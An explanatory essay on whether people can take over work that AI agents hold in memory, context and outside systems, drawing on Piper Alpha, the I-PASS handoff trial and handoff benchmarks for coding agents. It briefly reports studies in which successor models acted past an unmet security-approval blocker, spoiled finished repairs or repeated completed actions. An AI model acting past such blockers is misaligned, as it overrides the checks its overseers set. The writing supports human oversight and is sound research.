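# Illegibility of operational state held inside AI systems

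## What people need in order to take over work an AI has been doing

AI systems now run continuing functions for organisations, such as purchasing, benefits decisions and software maintenance. At almost any time, some orders are in transit, some claimants are waiting for an answer and some software repairs are half finished. Operational state is all the information a running process holds, and all the actions it has started, that its next steps depend on. If people want to take the function back, perhaps because the system has misbehaved or its provider has withdrawn it, they need this state to be legible, meaning that a competent person can read and use it in the time available without the system that wrote it.

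Most of these systems are agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools such as files, web services or payments. A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work from a predecessor to a successor, either of which may be a person or an AI. Much recent research concerns one AI model taking over from another. Handoffs to people pose an additional difficulty, because people and AI systems share no work state by default. *CrabOS* (2026) points this out and proposes a work environment that both would use.

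### What a successor needs

Information about the current situation is the easiest to supply, because a successor can often find it by looking. For example, they can count the boxes of gloves in the store room or check which invoices remain unpaid.

Commitments in progress are harder to see. These are unfinished things that someone has promised or begun and that others rely on. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2026) gives a small example. A user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice, the payment goes through, and then a different model takes over. If the new model starts the task again, it may pay twice. If it sees that the invoice is paid and assumes the task is finished, it won't send the receipt. It must also honor the user's confirmation, even though that confirmation changed nothing in any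 payment system.

A successor also needs the reasons for past decisions. A caseworker who finds a benefit claim on hold has to know whether the agent was waiting for a payslip or suspected fraud, because the next step differs. The recorded reason for a decision, its rationale, may not be the reason that produced it. The successor needs working know-how too, which no single decision captures. For example, a supplier's web form might fail on any order above fifty lines, so longer orders have to be split in two.

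Someone who knows all of this still can't take over the work without the credentials, the tools and the authority to use them. Good security practice can further separate knowledge of the work from access. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, a vault holds the keys to outside services, and the program that runs Claude, the company's AI model, never handles them. This protects the keys from theft, but it also means that a perfect copy of the agent's notes would not let anyone log in to the supplier's website.

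### Where the state sits

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes one step of an agent's work as a formula:

a = π_θ(x, R(M, x), g)

The action a depends on the new input x, the current goals g, and R(M, x), which is whatever the agent retrieves from its memory M because it seems relevant to the input. The model is π, with weights θ. The agent updates M after each action, so one bad entry can affect many later steps. The symbols correspond to actual places where a successor might look.

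Weights are the numbers inside a model, set by training, that determine how it responds. They hold general skill, including much of the know-how a successor would want, but usually nothing about this week's orders, because in most agents the weights do not change while the agent works. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes experimental systems that do write experience into weights as they go. The model can use that experience quickly, but it is very hard for anyone to inspect, and nobody can delete a single fact from it the way they could delete a row from a database.

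The context window is the text and other input a model can take into account at one time. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it is a million tokens (words or parts of words), according to Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026). It has to hold the instructions, the conversation, tool results and every file the agent has read. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces the history with a shorter version and the agent continues from that. This is called compaction. More is lost when a session ends. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

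Agent memory is information that an agent stores outside the context window and retrieves later. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, it is a directory of files that Claude can create, change and delete, and that a person could open. Other agents keep databases, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text.

Much of the state lies outside the AI system, in the payments the agent has made, the messages it has sent and the records it has altered. These changes remain after the agent stops, and Ding and colleagues note that they often cannot be undone. People can refund a payment or apologize for an email, but neither action removes the original.

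The rest of what people need may be on the provider's servers. OpenAI's Assistants API let developers build assistants whose definitions and conversation threads OpenAI stored. OpenAI shut it down on August 26, 2026, after a year's notice, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. An earlier version of the guide told developers that OpenAI would provide no automated tool for moving the stored threads to the replacement. In the forum thread *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown*, one developer could still read the assistant's document store, but requests for its instructions on what to do with the documents returned only an error.

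### How a record can fail its reader

Sometimes an agent abandons a failed approach without recording it, and a month later its successor tries the same thing. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, guarded against this in a project of several days by having the agent keep a progress file that included failed approaches and why they failed. Repeated summarising can also remove information that was recorded. Du gives the example of an instruction from an agent's first day never to call the production database (the live one that customers depend on) directly, which drops out by the third round of summaries because it came up only once. Rarely mentioned instructions are easy to lose this way, including some that seldom come up because they guard against rare disasters.

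People may be unable to read a record because of its form, as with weights and embeddings, or because it is encrypted. OpenAI's developer reference gives an example of a compacted conversation in which the user's own message comes back as ordinary text, while the compacted history comes back as an encrypted string. A model's reasoning can also come back encrypted, according to a specification that appears in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*. The developer can feed the encrypted reasoning into the next turn, so the work continues smoothly as long as the same provider's model is doing it, but a person who takes over cannot read the reasoning.

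Records can also be too long to read. Mishra-Sharma mentions a project in which Claude built a C compiler, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run, over roughly 2,000 sessions. Reviewing each session for five minutes would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Keeping everything is therefore a poor solution to missing records, because the information a reader needs is there but much harder to find.

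Finally, the record may be untrue. A note can state something false, or it can mention a fact but misrepresent its importance. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies blockers, which are conditions that forbid an action until somebody meets them. In one example, a reviewing model finds that a document may not leave the company without a security approval, and that the approval is missing. The handoff note mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next model acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. A person who searched the note for the word "approval" might well find it and feel reassured. The researchers varied the kind of note that reached the acting model across 1,296 runs, in all of which the reviewing model had correctly spotted a blocker. After several simulated rounds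 of compression, 97.2% of notes had weakened or lost the blocker.

### Investigating, justifying, resuming

Whether a record is good enough depends on its purpose. An investigator needs to know what happened and in what order, a claimant whose application has failed wants a justification, and a person taking over the work needs to know what to do next.

US rules on federal records distinguish these purposes. *What records are required to provide for adequate documentation of agency business?*, a section of the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires records that help officials and "their successors in office" to act. Separately, it requires records that allow proper scrutiny by Congress and records that protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions. The rule also covers commitments that officials make orally or electronically, which tend to get lost.

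A record can serve one of these purposes well and be nearly useless for another. A complete log, meaning an automatic, time-stamped record of events, would show an auditor the second at which the INV-42 payment was made, but it might not show that the receipt hasn't been sent, because a log lists only things that have happened. A carefully argued refusal letter may satisfy a court without telling the next caseworker about a phone call due on Thursday. A handover note such as "Chase the certificate, pay nothing until it comes" is enough for someone to continue the work, but if the agent overwrites the note every evening, an investigator who arrives a month later has no history to study.

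Anthropic's hosted service comes closer than most designs to serving both the investigator and the successor. It keeps a session log outside the context window, and the software only adds to this log. If the program running Claude crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event. It can also reread what led up to any earlier action. This works because the successor is another copy of the same software, whereas a person taking over with the same log would again have too much to read.

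### An invented example: 212 open orders

In a hypothetical case, a hospital switches off an AI agent that has done its purchasing for a year, and a human buyer takes over 212 open orders.

The ordering system lists the supplier, quantity, price and delivery date for all 212 orders, but it has no field for promises that the agent made or received in chat. Nine of the orders depend on such promises. For example, one supplier agreed to hold a price if a second order followed by Friday, and another will deliver in two batches because the agent said the hospital would accept that. The system also marks one supplier as blocked, but the reason is stored only in the agent's memory. The supplier's sterile dressings may have failed a test, or there may have been a dispute about a late invoice. A buyer who is running short of dressings needs to know the reason before deciding whether to order from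 that supplier.

Suppose it takes one person ten minutes per order to search the messages, call the supplier if necessary and settle what is outstanding. For 212 orders, that is about 35 hours, or most of a working week. With good notes, it might take two minutes per order, or about 7 hours in total. Both times per order are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the scale. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses its title phrase for the extra effort that an insufficient handoff causes.

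Only nine of the 212 orders needed a ten-minute search, but the buyer has to do one for every order because nothing distinguishes the nine from the rest. Marking those nine in the ordering system would have taken little effort and cut the total search time to an hour and a half.

The blocked supplier needs a slightly fuller entry. Sun and colleagues divide a blocker into four fields, which record that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who has authority to settle it, and what to do in the meantime. The hospital's entry might read: "Do not order. Awaiting a new sterility certificate. The quality officer decides. Use the second supplier until then." When the researchers restored all four fields to a set of mostly damaged notes, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of runs to none. With everything restored except the stop label, the rate was 7.0%. The acting model had instructions to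 treat mere caveats as non-binding, so a wary human buyer working from damaged notes might do better than the 85.2% suggests, but would still have to guess who may lift the block.

It seems sensible to widen an AI system's authority only as far as people have shown that they can take over its work. The hospital's board presumably approved the agent on the understanding that it could always take purchasing back. The board can still switch the agent off, but that is of little use if nobody can continue the work. If switching it off would mean a week of confusion over surgical supplies, the board may tolerate a good deal of bad purchasing first. Taking over also gets harder with every promise the agent makes in chat, without anybody deciding that it should. The hospital could, for instance, let the agent negotiate in chat once it enters each promise in the ordering system.

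Human buyers also keep a lot in their heads, and hospitals manage when they leave partly because a former colleague will usually answer the phone. A hospital that has switched off an agent it no longer trusts is in a worse position, because asking the agent to explain its open orders means relying on the system it distrusts.

### Why not start afresh?

There is a good case that old state matters less than this suggests. The buyer can count the stock, read the order list and ask suppliers what they are expecting, and what the agent believed last month may be out of date. Users of AI agents routinely discard state and often get better results by doing so. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code to start a new session for each new task, because performance declines as old, irrelevant material accumulates in the context window. For a clean start, it suggests a short written brief with the goal,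 the constraints, the relevant files and the approaches already ruled out.

Ding and colleagues consider a similar objection, that designers may have left out ways of reversing an agent's state because most of that state is disposable. On this view, a wrong preference or a stale plan can simply be overwritten. They accept this for short-lived state, and insist on proper controls only where state both persists and has consequences. Some of their own evidence supports the objection, since certain systems built to learn from experience did worse over long periods than the same kind of system with no memory.

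For most of the hospital's 212 orders the objector is right, and the buyer can carry on from the ordering system alone. For the others, a short brief is a weaker answer, because Anthropic's advice assumes an author who was present for the earlier work and knows what matters, and after a sudden shutdown there may be no such person. The successor's own plan won't expose the gap either, because, as Deng and colleagues observe, a proposal can't reveal what it omits. "Check the payment, report success" looks like a good plan for INV-42 until one remembers the receipt. Their remedy is to list what is settled and what is still owed before the successor proposes anything, then check the whole plan against that list, though the check can't catch an obligation that the list omits.

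Hidden dangers are also hard to rediscover when people start over. Dressings from the blocked supplier look like any others, so the buyer can find out why the supplier was blocked only by repeating the test or accident that revealed the problem.

Fairness between cases is the easiest of the exceptions to miss. An AI agent handling benefits claims might spend the spring accepting bank statements from claimants whose employers would not issue payslips. A human successor who starts afresh in June would read that the regulations require payslips and refuse the next such claim. Taken alone, the refusal is defensible. But the claimant's neighbour, who has the same employer and also had no payslip, was paid in April, and the caseworker could not learn this from the claimant's file.

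## Shift handover in hospitals and the Piper Alpha disaster

Hospitals, power stations and oil platforms run through the night, so their staff hand unfinished work to one another every day. One of the most thorough investigations into a failed handover followed the destruction of Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, in 1988. The public inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, sat for 180 days and heard from about 260 witnesses.

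### The pump and the missing valve

Piper Alpha had two pumps, A and B, that injected condensate (a flammable liquid, mainly propane) into the pipeline that carried the platform's oil ashore. One pump ran while the other was on standby.

On the morning of 6 July the crew took pump A out of service for maintenance. Each job needed a permit to work, a form that authorises the job and alerts others to it. Pump A's pressure relief valve, which protects the pipework from bursting, was also due for a test. *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) reports that workers used the shutdown to remove the valve, under a separate permit. They almost certainly covered the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal plate that bolts over the end, but nobody tested it for leaks.

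The valve passed its test too late in the day for the workers to refit it, so they left that for the morning. Their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room, apparently during the shift change. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), the supervisor did not tell the operators the status of the job. The outgoing and incoming shifts discussed the maintenance on pump A but not the valve, which nobody had entered in the control room log or the maintenance log.

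At about 21:45 pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that pump A was out of service. They also knew that its maintenance had not begun (Macleod and Richardson, 2018, *Piper Alpha*), so it was reasonable to think it would still work. A production supervisor fetched pump A's permit and signed it off, and a maintenance supervisor signed it too. The operators then probably started pump A. The gap where the valve belonged was one floor up and about 15 metres away, out of sight from the pump.

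Condensate leaked from the blind flange and exploded at about 22:00. The inquiry thought that as little as 30 kilograms might have escaped. The blast started an oil fire, which burst the high-pressure gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, the first about twenty minutes later. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two members of a rescue crew.

This is the account the inquiry found most likely, and parts of it rest on inference. Most of the physical evidence sank, and no senior manager on the platform survived. Investigators also considered other explanations, including a blockage that burst the pipework around pump B. The Herald reported at the time that counsel for the firm that had worked on the valve argued that the truth might never emerge. If one of the other explanations were right, the handover would still have failed but would not have caused the explosion.

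### A true record in the wrong place

The night shift had all the access they needed, including the authority to sign off the permit and the means to start the pump. They also knew most of the current situation, but they didn't know about one commitment in progress, the day shift's intention to put the valve back in the morning.

The permit for the valve work was accurate, short and in plain English, and it was on the platform. But the safety office filed suspended permits by trade, so a search for pump A would not have turned it up. The control room sorted permits for active jobs into pigeonholes by location, and the pump and its valve were on different levels, so their permits would have been in different pigeonholes. Neither permit referred to the other. Filing by trade may well have suited the safety office, but it didn't help someone who had only a few minutes to decide whether pump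 A was safe to start. An AI purchasing agent could make the same mistake by filing its promises to suppliers by chat date when a buyer would look for them by order number.

The written procedure might have prevented this. It required maintenance staff and operators to meet, inspect the site and sign off permits together. But at the end of a shift the operators were busy with their own handover, and maintenance staff had got used to signing the form and leaving it for them. In a speech thirty years after the disaster, Cullen recalled that there was no set procedure for handovers and that staff operated the permit system "in a casual and unsafe manner".

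He also recalled the death of a rigger on Piper Alpha nine months before the disaster as a warning. The rigger died after a night shift improvised a lifting job without enough information from the day shift. An internal board investigated, but its report did not examine the quality of the handover. Management took the absence of reported problems with permits as a sign that all was well, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). That is an easy mistake to make, because a poor handover usually does no harm. On most nights pump B keeps running, and nobody finds out what the night shift didn't know. Similarly, an organisation that has never had to take work back from its AI agent has little evidence of whether the agent's notes are good enough to work from.

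Poor communication was not the only cause of the disaster. SPE's *Process Safety* argues that it would not have happened if someone had isolated the pump with a spade, a solid plate that seals a pipe. A spade works even if nobody has read the permit, and a similar safeguard is probably better than any note for the most dangerous commitments. In the hospital example from the previous section, the ordering software could refuse all orders to the blocked supplier until the quality officer lifted the block. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends planning maintenance to finish within one shift where possible, so that unfinished work does not have to be handed over.

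### The five parts of I-PASS

Hospitals have a more routine version of the problem. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, hand their patients to one another at each change of shift, and they do so more often now that rules limit their working hours. I-PASS is a scheme for these spoken and written handoffs. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. Starmer and colleagues tested it in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), and their definitions make each part's purpose fairly clear. The examples that follow concern an invented patient, a six-year-old girl with pneumonia.

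Illness severity is a judgement of how sick the patient is. It helps a doctor who takes over about eleven patients in one session decide where to look first. The buyer with 212 open orders had no similar guide to which orders needed attention first.

The patient summary covers what led to the admission, what has happened in hospital since, and the doctors' current assessment and plans. It therefore adds some of the reasons for past decisions. The girl's summary might record that the doctors changed her antibiotic on Tuesday because the first one gave her a rash. Without that explanation, the night doctor might see an unusual drug and switch her back to the first one.

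The action list transfers commitments in progress, such as "Check the blood result at ten" or "Phone her father after the scan." The researchers counted this part as complete if it listed the tasks clearly or stated that there was nothing to do, but not if it was blank. This rule is useful because a blank can mean either that nothing is outstanding or that nobody thought about it. The night shift on Piper Alpha could not tell from the logs which was the case.

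Contingency plans cover events that may never happen: "If her oxygen level falls, increase the oxygen and call intensive care." Again, the doctor could instead state that no trouble was expected. These plans pass on some know-how, because they include the predecessor's view of what is likely to go wrong and what would help. They also suit conditional promises, such as a supplier's offer to hold a price if a second order follows by Friday. On Piper Alpha, the plan could have been one line: "If pump B fails, do not start A, because its relief valve is out."

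In the synthesis, the receiver repeats the main points back and the person leaving corrects any mistakes. This checks whether the receiver has understood the other parts, though it meets none of the five needs itself.

I-PASS does not cover access and conveys only a little know-how. It doesn't need to do more, because the night doctor already has a login, the right to prescribe and years of training. Someone who takes over from an AI agent may have to quickly obtain a login and the authority to act.

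### How far the trial supports it

The trial ran from January 2011 to May 2013 on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. Research nurses searched patient records, incident reports and daily surveys of residents for medical errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

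The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning patient harm caused by errors, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Handoffs took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study was not randomised and had no comparison group of hospitals without I-PASS over the same period, so other improvements may account for some of the drop. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause, but they think I-PASS is the most likely explanation, partly because harm unrelated to errors hardly changed. This counts against some rival explanations, such as a healthier group of patients. It doesn't rule out another safety measure introduced at the same time, which would also have reduced only preventable harm. But the hospitals started in three staggered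 waves, which makes a single outside event a less likely cause.

Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, but medication errors, which made up nearly half the total at the start, did not fall significantly. Errors in taking a patient's history or carrying out a physical examination fell from 43 to zero. It is hard to attribute that drop to better handoffs, because doctors do much of this work when a patient first arrives.

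The results also varied widely between hospitals. Two of them started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, at least twice the rate of any other, and accounted for nearly two thirds of the fall in the number of errors. At the other seven, the rate fell from about 17.3 to 15.1 per 100, or 13%. At three hospitals the error rate did not change significantly, although their handoffs had improved too. Better handoffs evidently do not always reduce errors, or at least not by enough for a study of this size to detect.

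AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, called I-PASS "the gold standard for effective clinical handoffs" on the strength of this study. That seems generous. The trial is decent evidence that the whole programme helped, but it doesn't show how much the five headings contributed, because the programme also included a two-hour workshop, practice with simulated cases, senior doctors who observed handoffs and gave feedback, and a publicity campaign with posters. A company that added only those headings to its AI agent's notes would be copying the easiest part of the programme.

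### Read-back, questions and overlap

Read-back, the last part of I-PASS, has little recorded use outside hospitals. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) looked for 21 handover practices in earlier field observations from space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre. Nobody at any of these sites read information back during a handover or went through the topics in a fixed order. Both findings surprised the researchers, according to Ohio State University's *Strategies Could Make For Safer Shift Changes At Hospitals* (2004).

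These observations do not show that read-back is useless. The observers had collected their notes for other purposes, and the study recorded what people did without measuring whether it prevented errors. All the handovers they saw were also face to face, with questions from the person arriving, and those questions may serve much the same purpose as read-back.

Questions can also uncover information that the other person left out, whereas read-back only checks whether the receiver has understood what was said. Piper Alpha's night shift could have repeated perfectly that pump A was out of service and that its maintenance had not begun, and still have known nothing about the valve. Asking "Is anyone else working on that pump?" might have revealed the work on the valve, if the person answering knew about it. In 16 handovers at mission control, observers counted 75 questions, of which eight were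 attempts to catch errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" In most of the others, the speaker asked for more detail, raised a new topic or confirmed that the newcomer had understood.

Controllers there also passed on their opinions of decisions. In one case, an outgoing controller disagreed with a decision to leave on a power unit that had a hydraulic leak during the shuttle's return to Earth. A record of the decision alone would have left out the disagreement. Because the incoming controller heard about it, they could argue the point if the question came up again.

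Only mission control routinely had outgoing and incoming staff work side by side for an hour, which gave the person leaving time to notice and correct misunderstandings. The other three workplaces did this only when someone thought it necessary. All four made it obvious who was in charge. An ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" for the incoming person to plug in their headphones before the outgoing person had handed over, because plugging in meant taking control.

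### When the predecessor is an AI agent

An AI agent that is still running can offer its successor much of what a human colleague would, and in some respects more. It can answer questions about all 212 orders at any hour, though its account of its own reasons may not be accurate. It can stay available to its successor for weeks instead of an hour, and it can update an action list after every step, so that the notes aren't written in a few busy minutes at the end of a shift.

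Shared training is harder to reproduce when a human takes over from an AI agent. Residents can hand over a patient in two and a half minutes because the other doctor learned the same things, so they can leave much unsaid. Structured notes between AI agents can also leave out a great deal if the second agent is a copy of the same model, because it has the same training. A human buyer knows purchasing, but not the routines the agent has settled into over the year.

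This affects what the agent treats as unusual. It could compare each order with thousands of earlier ones and pick out the odd ones faster than any person. But after a year of splitting long orders to get them through a supplier's faulty web form, it may treat the workaround as normal and not mention it. An experienced human can make the same mistake, but is more likely to remember what was confusing when they were new to the job.

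Once the hospital switches the agent off, the buyer can no longer question it, work alongside it or have it correct a read-back. The first four parts of I-PASS can survive as text if the agent wrote them down. The hospital could restart the same model with the saved notes, but it would be rather like a new colleague with the same education who has just read the file, and it might fill gaps in the notes with plausible guesses. For some commitments, the buyer could instead read back to the other party, "I believe we have agreed to take this in two deliveries. Is that right?" A supplier can correct that, though it may recall the terms in its own favour.

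Patterson and colleagues found that human predecessors, with few exceptions, could not be contacted after the handover either. Those workplaces managed because incoming staff asked their questions before the outgoing person left. A hospital with time to plan could do the same by withdrawing the agent's credentials first and leaving it running for a while to answer questions. Withdrawing the credentials would also settle who was in charge, much as the headphones did. If the hospital distrusts the agent, the buyer would have to check its answers against suppliers' records. There will be no time for questions if the provider cuts off the service without warning.

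Shift workers also get a lot of practice at handovers, whereas a hospital may go years without having to take purchasing back from an agent. The hospital could create practice by giving a buyer ten open orders each month, with only the agent's notes to work from. The buyer would say what was outstanding on each order and what to do if something went wrong, and the agent and the suppliers would correct the answers.

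## Experiments in which one coding agent takes over another's unfinished task

Researchers can interrupt an AI agent at a chosen moment, save its files, and give the same unfinished work to several successors. *Handoff Debt* does this with coding agents, which write and repair software. It defines handoff debt as the successor's extra effort after an insufficient handoff, and measures it in steps and prompt tokens. A step is one action by the model or one result from a tool. Prompt tokens count all the text the model reads during the takeover, including text it rereads at every step.

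### Four ways to inherit a half-finished repair

The researchers took 75 tasks, each rated at between 15 minutes and four hours of work, from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source programs with tests that show whether a repair works. An agent running the model Qwen began each repair. The researchers saved its files after its first change to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 runs reached the last point, so there were 181 interruption points in all.

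Every successor received the original task and the half-changed files. One group received nothing else. A second also received the raw trace, the full record of the first agent's commands, edits and results. A third got summary notes, a short free-text account that Qwen wrote from the trace, and a fourth got structured notes with fixed fields. Software filled in some of those fields from the logs, such as which files had changed and how the last test went. Qwen wrote the others, including what it had finished, what it was unsure about, what might need undoing and what to do next.

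The successors were Qwen, Gemma and Devstral, three fairly small models that anyone can download. Each model took over at each of 181 interruption points, once with each of four kinds of inheritance, for a total of 2,172 runs.

| Successor received | Median length of first prompt (characters) | Median steps (Qwen / Gemma / Devstral) | Tasks solved (Qwen / Gemma / Devstral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 | 99 / 49 / 175 | 46.4% / 42.5% / 34.3% |
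| Raw trace | 87,000 | 41 / 21 / 73 | 52.5% / 49.2% / 49.2% |
| Summary notes | 9,800 | 53 / 33 / 123 | 51.4% / 44.2% / 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 10,000 | 55 / 39 / 125 | 50.8% / 43.6% / 44.8% |

Compared with files only, any record of the earlier work cut median steps by 20 to 59% and prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. The raw trace saved the most steps for all three models, but not always the most tokens, because a model has to reread a long trace at every step. The pattern held when the researchers repeated 40 of the takeovers three times each, and when Gemma and Devstral did the first part of the work instead of Qwen.

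The gains in tasks solved were smaller and more varied, ranging from 1.1 to 14.9 percentage points. They were statistically significant for all three models with the raw trace, but only for Devstral with notes.

### Most of Devstral's gain came from leaving things alone

The repair was still unfinished at 110 of the 181 points. Successors with only the files completed between 13.6% and 23.6% of these repairs, depending on the model. With the best kind of record for each model, they completed between 23.6% and 28.2%, so most of the repairs stayed unfinished even then. Gemma did very slightly worse with either kind of notes than with no notes.

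At another 61 points, Qwen had already fixed the fault when the researchers interrupted it, so the successor only had to avoid spoiling the repair. Devstral spoiled 14 of the 61 repairs when it had only the files, and one when it had summary notes. Avoiding this damage accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks that Devstral solved with summary notes. Only three of the 17 were unfinished repairs that it completed. A human buyer without notes could do similar damage by reopening an order that the purchasing agent had already settled.

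### Why a failed test makes takeover expensive

Takeover took the most steps at the 31 points where the first agent had seen a test fail and had just tried to fix the problem for the first time. From there, successors given only the files needed a median of 122 steps (Qwen), 63 (Gemma) or 191 (Devstral), compared with 101, 49 and 169 when they took over after the first agent's first edit.

By this stage the first agent has learned things that its files don't contain. A successor can see that a line has changed, but not which test failed, what the error was, or why the first agent thought the change would help. It also can't tell whether the change is a finished repair or a guess that the first agent was about to abandon. To find out, the successor has to rerun the tests and work out the reasoning for itself. Devstral solved 12 of these 31 tasks with the raw trace and six without it.

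The tasks where Qwen failed a test are likely to be harder, which probably explains some of the extra cost. This doesn't affect the comparison between Devstral with and without the trace, since both started from the same points, but 31 is a small sample.

Structured notes could also omit important details. In one repair to pytest, a tool for testing programs, the notes did not make clear whether the tests had passed. The successor with those notes failed, while successors with the trace or the summary succeeded. But in a repair to Sphinx, which produces documentation, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. Its notes identified the fault, the relevant test and the first agent's doubts about its partial fix.

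### The price of a note

*Handoff Debt* does not count the cost of writing the notes, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Without the task description, a typical raw trace is about 80,000 characters long, or some 20,000 tokens. The model that writes the notes reads this once and produces at most 1,600 tokens. Summary notes then saved a Qwen successor about a million prompt tokens, so writing notes would be worthwhile even if a successor used only one set in fifty. Providers often charge much less for text that a model rereads. If rereading cost a tenth as much, a successor would have to use one set in five, which still seems easy to meet for work that anybody cares about.

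For a human successor, the main constraint is reading time. At an ordinary reading speed, the 80,000-character raw trace takes nearly an hour, while the notes, at fewer than 3,000 characters, take about two minutes. The trace saved the models the most steps, but a person would find it the hardest record to use. Human predecessors may also skimp on notes, because writing them takes time and mainly benefits someone else. An agent can write them for a few pence, so an organisation has little excuse for accepting files without notes from it.

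### Whether the successor respects what is settled

A software test can show that a repair works, but not whether the agent taking over kept a promise or repeated an action. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) examines this more directly with HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks.

In 739 of the tasks, a model continues a conversation, an order-handling job or a piece of coding that another model began. For example, a user and the first model agree on a plan, and the user later changes the region it applies to. The successor must keep the plan, report the new region and drop the old one. In an order task, the first model has updated a delivery address, and the successor must report the update without repeating it. Each task has 8 to 17 yes-or-no criteria, all of which the successor must meet to pass.

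Six models took over from the same histories. In one condition they received structured state, a digest written by GPT-4.1 of the facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. In another they received a recent transcript, the end of the original record cut to the digest's length. In a third they received the full history.

| Successor | Recent transcript | Structured state | Full history |
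|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

Structured state raised the pass rate for all six models, and full history raised it further. GPT-5.4 still failed more than two fifths of the tasks with the full history, but it passed 85.3% when given the correct current state. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in working out the current state from a long history, which a person reading a log also has to do.

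With structured state, Kimi K2 passed more tasks outright, but the average share of criteria it met fell from 82.8% to 79.5%. It did better on conversations and worse on orders.

The gains in pass rate are also fragile, so they are weak support for any particular format. Li and colleagues rescored the tasks with one additional check: whether the successor had reported the order's status correctly in a particular field. Structured state then lowered the pass rate for five of the six models by roughly 4 to 10 points, although most of those falls were within the margin of error. Only GPT-5.4 kept its gain.

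The two studies also disagree about prose summaries. In *Handoff Debt*, free-text summaries did about as well as structured notes. In HSC-Bench, GPT-5.4 passed only 42.8% of tasks with a prose summary, fewer than with the recent transcript. A length limit had cut off many of the summaries, but structured state still scored slightly higher on average when only intact summaries were counted.

Successors sometimes repeated an action even when their records showed it was finished. With structured state, they correctly reported the completed address update in 87.3% of order tasks, compared with 77.3% with the recent transcript. The share of tasks with no more than one update was about 95% with either record. In the 19 tasks where both kinds of record explicitly included the completed update, successors with structured state still repeated it in two of 114 runs. This is rare, but if the action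 were a payment, an organisation would also want its payment software to reject duplicates.

The other 300 tasks in HSC-Bench come from real coding work, and their results are firmer. In these tasks, the successor has to identify the lines of code relevant to a fault. Structured state helped all six models, especially when the first agent had opened the right file early and then moved to others. The digests kept 93% of the relevant file names the first agent had come across, compared with 12.6% for the recent transcripts.

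GPT-5.4 wrote the 739 synthetic continuation tasks, which may have helped it rank first. In the coding tasks, the successor writes a progress report but never edits a file. The researchers excluded tasks that a model could do too well from the recent transcript alone. That makes sense for testing whether older information survives the handoff, but it means HSC-Bench can't show how often an ordinary handoff depends on such information. In the hospital example, only nine of 212 orders depended on it.

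### People who inherit code from an AI

The main limit of both studies is that every successor was a model. A person reads far more slowly and gets tired, but may also notice that a note makes no commercial sense, or phone someone. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares agents that build on other agents' code with agents that build on human code. It leaves out human successors because including them would have required recruiting many developers.

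People often take over AI-written code. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, studied more than 1,000 files from 100 popular software projects and found that humans did most of the later work on the AI-generated files. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that humans made 87.7% of the recorded changes to agent-written code, though some of them presumably had help from an AI.

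*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a takeover experiment with human developers. One set of developers added a feature to a web application, some of them using AI assistants. Another 75 developers, nearly all professionals, then extended a stranger's version without AI help. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from saving an hour and a half to losing 38 minutes.

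This is mildly reassuring about the code itself. But the study was done in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and a human had steered the AI throughout. The developers also inherited finished features that passed their tests, so they didn't have to work out what someone else had left unfinished.

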